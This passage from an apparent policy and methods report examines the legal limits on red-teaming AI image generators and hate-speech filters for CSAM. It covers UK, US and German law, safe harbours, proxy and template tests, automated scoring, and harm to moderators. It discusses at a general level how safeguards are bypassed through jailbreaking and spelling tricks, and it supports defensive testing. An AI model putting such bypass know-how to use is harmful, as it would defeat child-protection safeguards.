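Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term means anything made or adapted for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. In a May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the UK Government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise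 AI developers.

The definition may still cover some test records. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so a saved prompt that gets an ordinary image model to produce CSAM could count as a generator if someone wrote it for that purpose. A red team's file of successful bypasses might then be illegal to keep even after the team had deleted every image. No court has ruled on this. Section 72 has a defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime. It might well protect an honest team, but again the accused has to prove it.

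Section 75 widens an existing offence, possession of a "paedophile manual". The offence previously covered advice about sexually abusing children but not advice about making AI images. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation had found guides to making these images on dark web forums in 2023. The amended offence in England and Wales and Northern Ireland covers advice or guidance about creating them, and section 76 creates a Scottish equivalent. A detailed write-up of how testers defeated a model's safeguards against CSAM could be covered even if it contained no images. Possession for a legitimate reason is a defence, but it will be harder to rely on if a team circulates its write-up widely.

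### The testing defence

To protect testers, section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised people a defence to certain offences, listed in section 112, while they test technology. The original bill would have covered only child sexual abuse material. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government had widened the power to cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming. "Extreme pornography" is a legal category that includes realistic depictions of rape and life-threatening violence.

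The list leaves out some offences that filter testers could commit:

| Material or tool | What is criminal in England and Wales | On the section 112 list |
|---|---|---|
| Indecent images of children | Making, sharing, possessing | Yes |
| Tools made for creating those images | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Yes |
| Advice on creating those images | Possessing | Yes |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing | Yes |
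| Fake intimate images of an adult without consent | Creating, requesting | Yes |
| Pornography in which adults play children under 16 | Possessing, publishing | No |
| Tools for faking intimate images of adults | Making, adapting, supplying | No |

A test of a CSAM filter needs material that closely resembles CSAM but is not, such as pornography in which adults play children. In its guidance *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Justice told anyone in England and Wales who held such pornography to delete it before 6 November 2026, when possession became an offence. The same applied to pornography showing strangulation or sex between certain relatives. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to these offences, and testing may qualify. But a company with a large store of ordinary pornography for testing should now check what is in it and record why it is keeping anything that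 the new offences cover.

The definition of testing leaves a larger gap. The defence can cover work to find out whether a technology may create prohibited material, or whether it was made or adapted to do so. That includes red teaming an image generator and any filters attached to it. But a filter that scans uploads to a social network doesn't create anything, so on a plain reading, section 111 doesn't cover running illegal images through it to count how many it misses, although Ofcom now recommends such filters for certain services.

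Sections 111 and 112 have been in force since 29 June 2026, but they only give the Secretary of State the power to create the defence by regulations. A tester has no protection until the Secretary of State has made those regulations and authorised that tester, and there is no sign yet that any regulations exist. The new offences in sections 72 and 75 were not yet in force in August, but making or possessing the images was illegal long before the Act. A developer that began testing today, relying on section 111, would therefore be committing a crime.

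According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Office left the details to regulations because the technology changes quickly, the conditions will be technical, and the government may need to authorise new testers promptly. Parliament must approve the regulations but will not vote on individual authorisations. The regulations may impose fees on testers and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The government also promises an expert group to design safeguards against leaks and support for the researchers' wellbeing.

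### Should testing be compulsory?

Child protection groups welcomed the power but wanted testing to be mandatory. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, said that testing "cannot be optional", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Govender called for a duty on developers to use the new defence. The Internet Watch Foundation wants tests before release to ensure that nobody can adapt an AI system to generate CSAM, and says that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them".

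The developers with the weakest safeguards are probably also the least likely to volunteer for an expensive test that needs government permission and may go badly. A purely voluntary scheme would then mostly produce evidence about the more careful companies.

A universal duty, however, would require many more organisations to produce illegal images and keep them secure, including small companies with no experience of it. Requiring them to commission tests from a few authorised bodies instead would avoid most of this. Models that anyone can download also seem unable to meet the standard that the Internet Watch Foundation proposes, because users can retrain them after release and existing defences against this are weak.

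The Act already gives some developers an indirect reason to test. Section 99, in force since June 2026, makes it an offence to make or supply a tool for faking intimate images. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used without consent, and it is hard to see how a company could prove this without having tested its safeguards. But testers who create a fake intimate image of an adult who hasn't consented risk committing an offence themselves. They can avoid this risk by using only adults who have consented.

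### American law and the case for a safe harbour

US law generally protects hateful text, but the federal ban on child pornography covers computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from photographs of a real child. The ban has no exception for research. A red teamer who asks a model for such an image and saves the result has knowingly made and possessed it, even with a good motive.

Federal law offers a narrow defence to possession for someone with fewer than three images who promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This is of little use for a systematic test. If one prompt in a thousand succeeded, 10,000 prompts would produce ten images, which is too many for the defence, and the team could not keep even one as a failure case.

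The Constitution gives testers only limited protection. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography partly because no real child was involved in making it. Congress then passed a narrower law. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of home possession of obscene AI-generated images of children, but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. A company testing a model in its office can't rely on that ruling, which concerned private possession at home, especially when it doesn't know whether the model will reproduce a real child's face.

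David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM from US companies, was the only group with federal authorisation to handle it when Mithani wrote. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and view the images, which delays the fix.

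Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, proposes a safe harbour, meaning a legal promise not to prosecute people who test in good faith under set conditions. Pfefferkorn would prefer a short, narrow act of Congress. Alternatively, the Justice Department could issue a public "comfort letter" or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, although Pfefferkorn doubts these would work on a large scale.

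The comfort letter has a precedent. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy covers people who look for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the system's owner.

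The precedent is useful but not a close match, because a security researcher can often demonstrate a flaw without taking any data, whereas a successful CSAM test creates the material that the law bans. A federal policy also wouldn't bind state prosecutors. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites a count of 45 states with laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, but as Mithani notes, a state exception doesn't protect testers from federal charges.

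OpenAI asks states to protect good-faith detection, reporting, safety research and red teaming, but not negligent or reckless conduct. It asks the federal government for "clear protections for good-faith image-based red teaming", so Congress had evidently not passed any by April 2026. OpenAI also wants states to make clear that attempts to produce CSAM are crimes even when a safeguard blocks the output. This would help prosecutors with real offenders but make testing without a safe harbour riskier, because testers could face charges even for blocked prompts.

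Critics fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to claim the protection. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would make impersonation harder, but it would exclude independent academics and charities, who are the most likely to publish results that embarrass a company. The British system of named testers could include them and still keep impostors out, if the government is willing to authorise its critics. Pfefferkorn has also met resistance in Congress from people who see a safe harbour as a favour to big technology companies.

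### The German position

Germany's criminal code bans possession of realistic child abuse images as well as real ones. It exempts people who possess them or pass them on solely to carry out state tasks, agreements with a competent public authority, or official or professional duties. It is unclear whether a company's own safety testing counts as a professional duty, so an agreement with an authority looks safer. German law on hateful material is stricter than British or American law. It bans the public use of Nazi symbols, for example, but makes exceptions for research and teaching.

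### Terms of service and contractual safe harbours

A test that breaks no criminal law may still break a contract. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using prompts to get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) without the company's authorisation. Read literally, both rules forbid much of what an outside red team does.

The usual penalty for breaking a service's terms is losing the account. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether its model reproduced frames from films. Lawsuits are rarer, but in 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, alleging among other things that the group had broken X's terms by collecting posts for research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, after the group had spent months defending itself.

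In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues called on AI companies to offer researchers two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and under a technical one, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers could decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't just choose friendly researchers. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

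Progress since then has been modest. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from platforms' control over access rather than from the ban. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to look for ways to bypass their safeguards, but notable programmes concerned biological and other weapons rather than hate or pornography.

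None of these promises would protect anyone who generates CSAM, because a company can waive its own right to sue but can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. They would be most useful for tests with legal hate speech and pornography, where the contract is often the main legal obstacle. Each promise binds only the company that makes it, so a team repeating Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five commercial filters would have to check five sets of terms.

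## Building a test with less harmful material

A team that is legally allowed to test a filter still has to decide where to get test items and how many it needs. Those two choices largely determine how much abusive material people have to read and how much new abusive material the testing creates.

### Where test items come from

Teams can collect posts from platforms, write items themselves, have software fill templates with different terms, or have a language model generate the text.

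Collected posts are the most realistic, and copying them creates no new abuse, but hateful ones are hard to find. If one post in a hundred is hateful, a team needs a random sample of about 100,000 posts to get 1,000 hateful ones, and annotators have to read all 100,000. Many teams search for keywords instead, which is much quicker but mostly finds obvious abuse and can distort the sample. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a well-known dataset in which over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic. A filter that flagged every mention of Jewish people, harmless or not, would score very well on that part of the data.

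Reusing a collection that someone else has already labelled takes the least work. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of hate speech moderation on the streaming site Twitch, took 20,000 hateful and 20,000 harmless statements from ToxiGen, so the auditors did not have to write new ones. But filter developers can download the same files, and if they used them to build the filter, the test will overstate how well the filter works.

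People who write their own test posts can target a suspected weakness without reading thousands of posts to find examples. But they have to think up abuse, which may be as unpleasant as reading it, and invented posts tend to be tidier than real ones. The risk of misuse depends on what the writers are asked to do. Plain insults give an evader very little, but a post revised until the filter accepts it could be used immediately. DynaHate, a dataset of 41,134 items, came from people trying to fool a classifier in this way, and about 54% of it is hateful.

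### Short tests for one kind of error

Templates let testers generate many test sentences from a few written ones. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) used them to apply functional testing, a method from software engineering, to hate speech filters. A functional test is a small set of items that check the same ability. One set might express hatred openly, as in "I hate [GROUP]", and another might deny it, as in "No [GROUP] deserves to die". If a filter fails the second set, its developer knows what is wrong, whereas a miss rate over 1,000 assorted posts doesn't reveal the cause.

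To choose the tests, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They listed 59 abilities and kept 29, 18 concerning hateful text and 11 concerning harmless text that resembles it. They left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful. The finished set has 3,728 items.

At the end of 2020, Perspective classified 77% of all items correctly, but it got 89.5% of the hateful items right and only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It correctly classified under 4% of the denials of hatred and under a fifth of the items in which someone quotes or mentions abuse to object to it. These results are too old to describe today's filters, but they show that a filter's overall accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on particular kinds of items.

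Templates could also reduce exposure more than they did in this case. Of the 3,901 items in the first version, 3,495 came from 460 templates, and the team wrote the other 406 individually. Ten annotators read about 2,000 filled-in items each, so that five people checked every item. Checking the templates before the placeholders were filled in would have reduced the number of texts from 3,901 to 866. But a sentence can be vicious about one group and merely odd about another, so someone should still read a sample of the filled-in versions.

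The sentences average under nine words and most are crude, so they offer little to anyone who wants to write hate speech. The main exception is a group of five tests with altered spellings, which together form a short list of familiar evasion tricks. The bigger drawback is a lack of realism. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result only rules out a particular weakness, and they recommend using the tests alongside real posts.

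*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 25 tests for Mandarin and 27 for each of the others. It dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Native-speaking experts wrote the 36,582 items by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Covering ten languages therefore took far more hateful writing than covering one, even with short tests.

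### Text written by a model

ToxiGen, from 2022, was an early attempt to write examples with a language model. Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences for each of 13 groups, as well as sets of toxic ones, and showed GPT-3 a few at a time to get more of the same kind. About 98% of the resulting statements contain no slurs or swearing. The best argument for generating hate speech without such words is that keyword searches seldom find it.

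The labels are less reliable than HateCheck's because they record what Hartvigsen and colleagues asked GPT-3 to write, not what it wrote. People checked only a small part of the collection. In one check with 62 toxic prompts, annotators judged 42 of the 62 ordinary outputs toxic. When a classifier steered GPT-3 towards text that would fool that classifier, they judged only 25 of 62 toxic. A perfect filter would therefore appear to miss about a third of the hate speech in the ordinary outputs if it were scored against the labels.

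The Twitch auditors reduced this problem without reading 40,000 statements. They kept a statement only if a classifier's score agreed strongly with its label, which meant at least 0.8 for hateful statements and at most 0.2 for harmless ones. But this also removed the hateful statements that the classifier failed to recognise. Other filters would probably have struggled with those too, so the remaining test is likely to be too easy.

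Generated text also has the greatest potential for misuse, because it adds hateful statements that did not exist before. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their methods to spread machine-written hate speech, but argue that ignoring the possibility doesn't make it go away. That is a fair defence of studying the problem. ToxiGen's size is easier to justify for training filters, one of their aims, than for testing them, which takes far fewer items.

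### How many items a test needs

For a miss rate p measured on n randomly chosen harmful items, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In the running example, the filter missed 8% of 1,000 hateful posts. With the same miss rate, other sizes of test would give:

| Hateful posts | Expected misses | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
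| 100 | 8 | ±5.3 |
| 250 | 20 | ±3.4 |
| 1,000 | 80 | ±1.7 |
| 4,000 | 320 | ±0.8 |

With 250 posts instead of 1,000, the company gets half the precision for a quarter of the exposure. That is enough if it will accept any miss rate below 15%, because the true rate is probably between 4.6% and 11.4%. If the limit is 10%, 250 posts are too few to tell whether the filter meets it, while 1,000 are just about enough.

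A small test is also worse at finding rare problems. Suppose one miss in twenty comes from a trick that nobody at the company knows about. The trick will almost certainly appear at least once among 80 misses, but there is a 36% chance that it won't appear among 20.

The company can make its measurements more precise in other ways before it adds more abusive posts. Harmless items add almost nothing to testers' exposure, so it can use thousands of them to measure the false positive rate. When it compares two filters, it should run both on the same posts. Suppose a rival filter misses 60 of 1,000 abusive posts and the company's own misses 80. If the filters were tested on different posts, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a margin of error of ±2.2 points and could easily be due to chance. If they were tested on the same posts and both missed 55 of them, the margin would shrink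 to about ±1.1 points, and the rival would be clearly better.

A test built from templates is less precise than its number of items suggests. Twenty sentences, each repeated with the names of seven different groups, make 140 items, but a filter that misses a sentence about one group will often miss it about the others. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as 20 independent items. Each of HateCheck's functional tests has between 30 and 189 items, which is enough to expose a serious weakness but not to rank two filters that perform about equally well.

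The formula fails when a filter misses nothing, because it gives a margin of zero, as if the filter were known to be perfect. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all n items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So if a filter misses none of 300 items, its miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. With 30 items, the limit rises to about 10%.

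By the same arithmetic, if 1% of attempts get through, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no failures on 300 items is therefore reassuring about ordinary users, who post abuse without trying to beat the filter, but it offers little reassurance about a patient attacker with many accounts.

### Harmless stand-ins

Some tests don't need prohibited material. The simplest proxy content only checks whether the system works. Antivirus companies have agreed to treat the EICAR test file, a harmless file of 68 characters, as a virus so that customers can check whether their scanner is running. Similarly, a platform could add a photograph of a teapot to its list of banned images and then try to upload it. If the upload fails and a report reaches the right person, the system is working. But this test doesn't show how well the filter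 recognises abuse that isn't on the list.

To test a hate speech filter without targeting a real group, a tester could fill templates with the name of an invented people. This would test whether the filter recognises the form of an insult, but it would hide some serious faults. One of the models that Röttger and colleagues tested classified only 35% of the template items about women correctly, but at least 69% of the same items about each of six other groups. A test with an invented group would have produced a single figure, which would not have shown this difference.

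Proxies matter most for CSAM, because making it is a crime even for most testers. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out 15 open problems in protecting children from AI-generated abuse across the development, release and maintenance of models. They mainly argue that AI safety methods usually assume researchers can look at the data and test the outputs, which they can't do with CSAM. By their account, in the United States only law enforcement can legally generate CSAM to test a model, and it may lack the money or expertise. Reporting hotlines can hold the material and train detectors on it but can't generate it. Developers generally can't do any of these things, so they either test proxy concepts or don't test for it at all.

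Thorn's rule of thumb assumes that a model can combine things it has learned separately, such as children and nude adults. In their own experiment, Kale and colleagues measured how easily this happens, using hair colour and glasses instead. They trained small image models on pictures of blondes without glasses and of people with glasses who weren't blonde. About 0.1% of the outputs showed a blonde with glasses when the training data included 750 pictures of people with glasses, and 1.5% did when it included 1,000.

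In a second version with black hair, they steered the model towards one feature for the first part of the generation process and towards the other for the rest. After training on just 250 pictures of glasses, the model combined the two features more than 25% of the time. A tester who relied on the simpler method could have concluded that a model was nearly safe when steering it differently would have produced the combination more often. It would have been hard to learn this lawfully with real CSAM.

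*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports the research that Elissa Redmiles, a member of the team, had described to Mithani. The team used a closer proxy, a child wearing glasses. They tested more than 20 automatic methods for detecting pictures of children in the training data, and the best found 94% of those pictures. Models trained on the remaining data still had a high probability of producing a child wearing glasses within 12 prompts, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. After further training on 1,000 pictures of children, the filtered models needed roughly as few prompts as the unfiltered ones.

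Creţu and colleagues acknowledge limits to what this test can show. CSAM is more complex than an image of a child with glasses, so a model that can generate the glasses images might still fail to generate CSAM. The proxy also covers only images with faces, nearly all of clothed people, whereas offenders may want particular poses or images without faces. A model that failed the glasses test might still be able to produce those. The team couldn't check how well the proxy matches CSAM, because generating CSAM would have been illegal for them.

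The proxy has a further limit when used to test a moderation filter rather than an image generator. A filter that blocks CSAM should let through a picture of a child in glasses, so the proxy can't measure how much CSAM the filter misses. A team could build and test a second filter that blocks pictures of children in glasses, but it would learn about the method of building filters, not the filter in use. To measure the actual miss rate, somebody with legal authority has to run the filter in use on real material.

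*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), guidance from the Technology Coalition, an industry group that works on child protection, is more positive. It accepts that legal limits restrict what tests can reveal, but argues that lawful prompts and scenarios still provide useful evidence about safeguards. It recommends that child safety specialists and lawyers help decide which risks a team can test directly and which need a proxy. It also warns that a lawful test can produce illegal images by accident, so a company needs a procedure for reporting them before testing starts. The group's standard template for reports to NCMEC tells investigators that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim.

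Proxy tests are clearly better than no tests, but a company could pass one and announce that its model can't produce CSAM when it has only shown this for the proxy material.

### Tests that produce no image

Another approach is to examine the model without looking at its output. Many abusive images are made with adaptors, small add-on files that specialise a public image model in a particular style, person or kind of content. Websites host huge numbers of them. Generating images to check each adaptor would be slow, and illegal in many places if the adaptor specialises in CSAM.

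In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) feed an image model random noise, the normal starting point for making an image. They record the activity in the model's internal layers while it processes the noise, and never turn the result into a picture. A simple classifier then learns which patterns of activity go with which kind of adaptor. The researchers tested this through authorised organisations on real adaptors made for CSAM (18 for one image model, 34 for a second and 74 for a third), and the classifier recognised all of them.

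Those samples are small, so by the rule of three the true miss rates could be as high as about 17%, 9% and 4%. The classifier also wrongly flagged up to about 4% of the other adaptors, although some of the pornographic ones may have been trained on CSAM. At that rate, a website that receives 100,000 new adaptors a month would get about 4,000 such flags, and its moderators couldn't lawfully check them by generating images. The method therefore seems better suited to choosing which uploads to hold for investigation than to deciding which are criminal.

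Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute go further in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) and don't run the model at all. They use the numbers in the adaptor to calculate the main direction in which it changes the image model. They used apparent age as a proxy for CSAM, training 300 adaptors on computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults. The method separated the three groups almost perfectly and made no confident mistakes on 627 adaptors trained on unrelated subjects such as birds and textures.

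This work exposed nobody to abusive images, but it shares the weakness of other proxy tests. Africa and colleagues say that success with age doesn't guarantee success with adaptors that combine children and sexual content. It would be sensible to develop such methods on harmless adaptors, as they did, and then have an authorised organisation confirm the result on a few harmful ones.

### Letting software write and score the test

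Automation is the most obvious way to spare people from reading harmful material. One program writes the attack prompts, the model under test answers them, and a second program scores the answers. A team can run 10,000 prompts this way without anyone reading all the answers.

However, automation produces more harmful text, because software doesn't get tired or upset and there is little to make the team stop. If 8% of the 10,000 prompts succeed, the team will have 800 harmful answers, when a few dozen might have been enough to identify the problem. The team should set a limit in advance, as it would if people were doing the work.

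People must also check the scorer, because its mistakes change the result. Suppose 800 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the scorer correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 720 harmful answers and 460 harmless ones, so the team will see a success rate of 11.8% when the true rate is 8%.

To correct this, annotators could read 200 flagged answers and 200 unflagged ones. They would find about 122 harmful answers in the first group and about two in the second, for a total of around 124 instead of 800. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about the unflagged answers. Two harmful ones in 200 could mean that the scorer missed only ten or so in the whole run, or more than 300. Reading more unflagged answers would therefore help most, and it would also be easiest on the annotators, since about 99% of those answers are harmless.

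This check is especially important if the scorer resembles the filter under test. A team that used the filter itself as the scorer would find no misses, and a scorer built from data similar to the filter's will often miss the same coded terms.

Larger test runs also produce more harmful outputs, and outsiders can easily misread the count. The Technology Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a very different result from 500 in 10 million. The failure rate is 50% in the first case and 0.005% in the second. If critics look only at the count, companies have a reason to test less.

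Software is weakest at inventing new kinds of attack. Kale and colleagues note that image models are especially vulnerable to prompts unlike those they were trained on, and that offenders quickly find new ways around safeguards, so skilled human testers are still necessary. The Technology Coalition likewise says that manual testing finds new problems, while automated testing gives broader coverage. A team can have a few people look for a new weakness and stop once they find one, then use software to measure how often it can be exploited.

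## What the work does to testers and annotators

Few researchers have measured how labelling harmful items or red teaming a model affects the people who do this work. The best evidence is about content moderators, who review posts, images and videos for online platforms and decide what to remove.

Moderators and annotators do similar work, and some people do both, but moderators usually do far more of it. Moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds for each decision, according to Spence and DeMarco's *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025). At that speed, an annotator could label the 1,000 hateful posts in the running example in three to eight hours, but a moderator may see such material every working day for years. Research on moderators is therefore a better guide to the effects of full-time annotation than to the effects of a single test.

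### How common mental illness is among moderators

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied two groups. One was 166 moderators, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who worked for international contractors and filled in questionnaires once. About 90% of them moderated pornographic or explicit material, and two-thirds material showing child abuse.

The other group was 45 people in the Seattle area, 19 of them moderators. The remaining 26 worked in technical support or data labelling and did not expect to see distressing content, so they were not the kind of annotators who label hate speech. Trained interviewers assessed all 45 for psychiatric disorders, then did so again three months later. The first round produced these results:

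| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD (questionnaire) | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression (questionnaire) | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms (questionnaire) | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking (questionnaire) | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Current PTSD (interview) | no interviews | 1 person | nobody |
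| Current mood disorder (interview) | no interviews | 3 people | nobody |

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have intrusive memories of a traumatic event and avoid whatever reminds them of it. "Probable" PTSD means that someone scored above a cut-off on a questionnaire. Five of the 19 US moderators (26%) did, but interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one of them. The 26% is therefore a better estimate of how many moderators ought to see a clinician than of how many have the disorder. Because the group was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 51%.

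The comparison group is a fairer baseline for the depression rates Gauthier and colleagues found than the 2% to 10% they cite for the general population. The general-population figures estimate how many people have the disorder in a given year and don't come from the same short questionnaire. In the comparison group, 31% also scored as probably depressed, and the two US groups did not differ significantly in PTSD or depression on the questionnaires. The moderators had more physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach trouble, while the comparison group drank more.

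The interviews produced larger differences, but these are less reliable than they look. Moderators averaged 5.6 on an 80-point scale of PTSD severity, against 0.04 in the comparison group. However, interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. They recorded such a trauma for just one member of the comparison group, although about two-thirds of that group had reported one on the questionnaire. The other 25 were evidently scored as zero. Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three moderators and no one in the comparison group. If three cases had fallen at random among the 45 participants, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time.

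The groups differed more substantially in past depression. Eleven of the 19 moderators had experienced major depressive disorder at some point, compared with seven of the 26 others, but some of the moderators may have had it before they took the job. Three months later the groups did not differ in depression, though moderators reported about 11 intrusive memories of their work in the previous two weeks, compared with about four in the comparison group.

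PTSD is also a poor measure of what hate speech does to its readers. The US diagnostic manual accepts repeated exposure at work to gruesome details of traumatic events as a possible cause of PTSD, even through a screen. Videos of torture would qualify, but racist insults probably wouldn't, however many an annotator has to read.

### Whether more exposure does more harm

Gauthier and colleagues found that the number of hours a day people spent on distressing material did not predict either PTSD or depression. Frequent negative thoughts, ongoing stress and avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking, were much better predictors. In both groups, people who thought their employer cared little about wellbeing tended to be more depressed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how the work is organised as well as on exposure.

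That is plausible, but the evidence for it also has problems. A bad workplace can make people depressed, but depressed people may also take a darker view of their workplace. Negative thoughts such as "I am a failure" are nearly symptoms of depression themselves, so a correlation between the two is unsurprising. Negative thoughts, stress and avoidance did predict some symptoms three months later, but the analysis apparently didn't adjust for how ill people were at the start, so it may only show that depressed people tended to stay depressed. Workplace culture didn't predict any later symptoms.

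Spence and DeMarco did find a relation between exposure and distress. They surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company in the entertainment industry. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores that suggested depression. The 29% who every day saw content they found distressing scored 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than once a month. They also had more secondary trauma, meaning symptoms that come from other people's suffering. An earlier anonymous online survey, published by Spence and colleagues in 2024, found the same pattern, and over a third of the moderators in it had moderate to severe distress.

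Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, but the increase came almost entirely among moderators who saw distressing content every day. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored only about 0.2 points higher than those who saw it less often. The cause could also run the other way, because moderators reported how often they saw content that *they* found distressing, and someone who is already anxious will probably find more of it distressing.

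The two results conflict less than they seem to. Spence and DeMarco compared people who saw distressing material daily with people who hardly ever did. Hours of exposure varied much less among the moderators Gauthier and colleagues studied. They typically spent about four hours a day or less on such material, perhaps because employers had set limits. The result for the international group suggests that a fourth hour adds little to the effect of three, but three hours could still have a much larger effect than none. The US calculation also included the comparison group, but it covered only 45 people and could easily have missed a modest effect. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger relation might appear at longer hours.

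Their method also made it harder to find a relation between exposure and harm. It tested hours of exposure while adjusting for intrusive memories of work and the distress they caused. If exposure harms people partly by giving them intrusive memories, this adjustment removes part of the effect.

A third survey, reported in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), covered 67 moderators, data labellers and AI testers with longer hours; 61% of them worked with content for 30 to 40 hours a week. Those who spent more hours a week on it slept worse, and the relation was somewhat stronger for hours worked without a break. On balance, exposure probably does matter, especially when it is daily and prolonged, but hours alone poorly predict who will become ill.

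### Whether the job causes the illness

None of these surveys can show that moderation makes people ill, because nobody assessed the moderators before they started. People with a history of depression may be more likely to take these jobs. The surveys could also understate the harm, since they cover only current staff and the moderators who suffer most may have resigned.

Self-selection is a particular problem with the 2024 survey because moderators traumatised by the work may have been keener to respond. Nobody could check that every respondent was a moderator, either. The later survey is much more trustworthy on self-selection because its response rate was 80%, but it covers only one company. Gauthier and colleagues recruited volunteers by email and flyer, partly during the pandemic, when many people were isolated. Microsoft funded their research but, they say, had no role in its design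 or analysis. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed people for longer, 18 months, but its participants were using a psychological support programme during the study.

Comparing moderators with customer support workers may also have made moderation look less harmful than it is, because customer support can be miserable work. Half of the 89 people in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved from customer support to moderation said their wellbeing had improved.

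### Writing abuse instead of reading it

Annotators read what someone else wrote, but testers who red-team a chatbot have to get it to produce the abuse, which may harm them in a different way. Gillespie and colleagues describe the job as taking on the persona of a harasser, racist or trafficker, devising a plan that person might use, and then judging how bad the result is. They suggest that testers who can't keep the persona separate from themselves may feel guilty or come to think badly of themselves, and they compare the risk to the "loss of self" sometimes seen in undercover police officers.

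Testers may be at risk of moral injury, which is distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral code. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this risk. It cites the finding that US veterans who killed people in war have more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after allowing for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and anxiety.

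These analogies are not very close. Soldiers and slaughterhouse workers kill, whereas a tester hurts nobody and may prevent harm. Pendse and colleagues answer this objection with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies reacted with stress, though less strongly when she communicated only by text. The experiment makes it believable that eliciting harm from a machine is unpleasant, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts or amounts to an illness.

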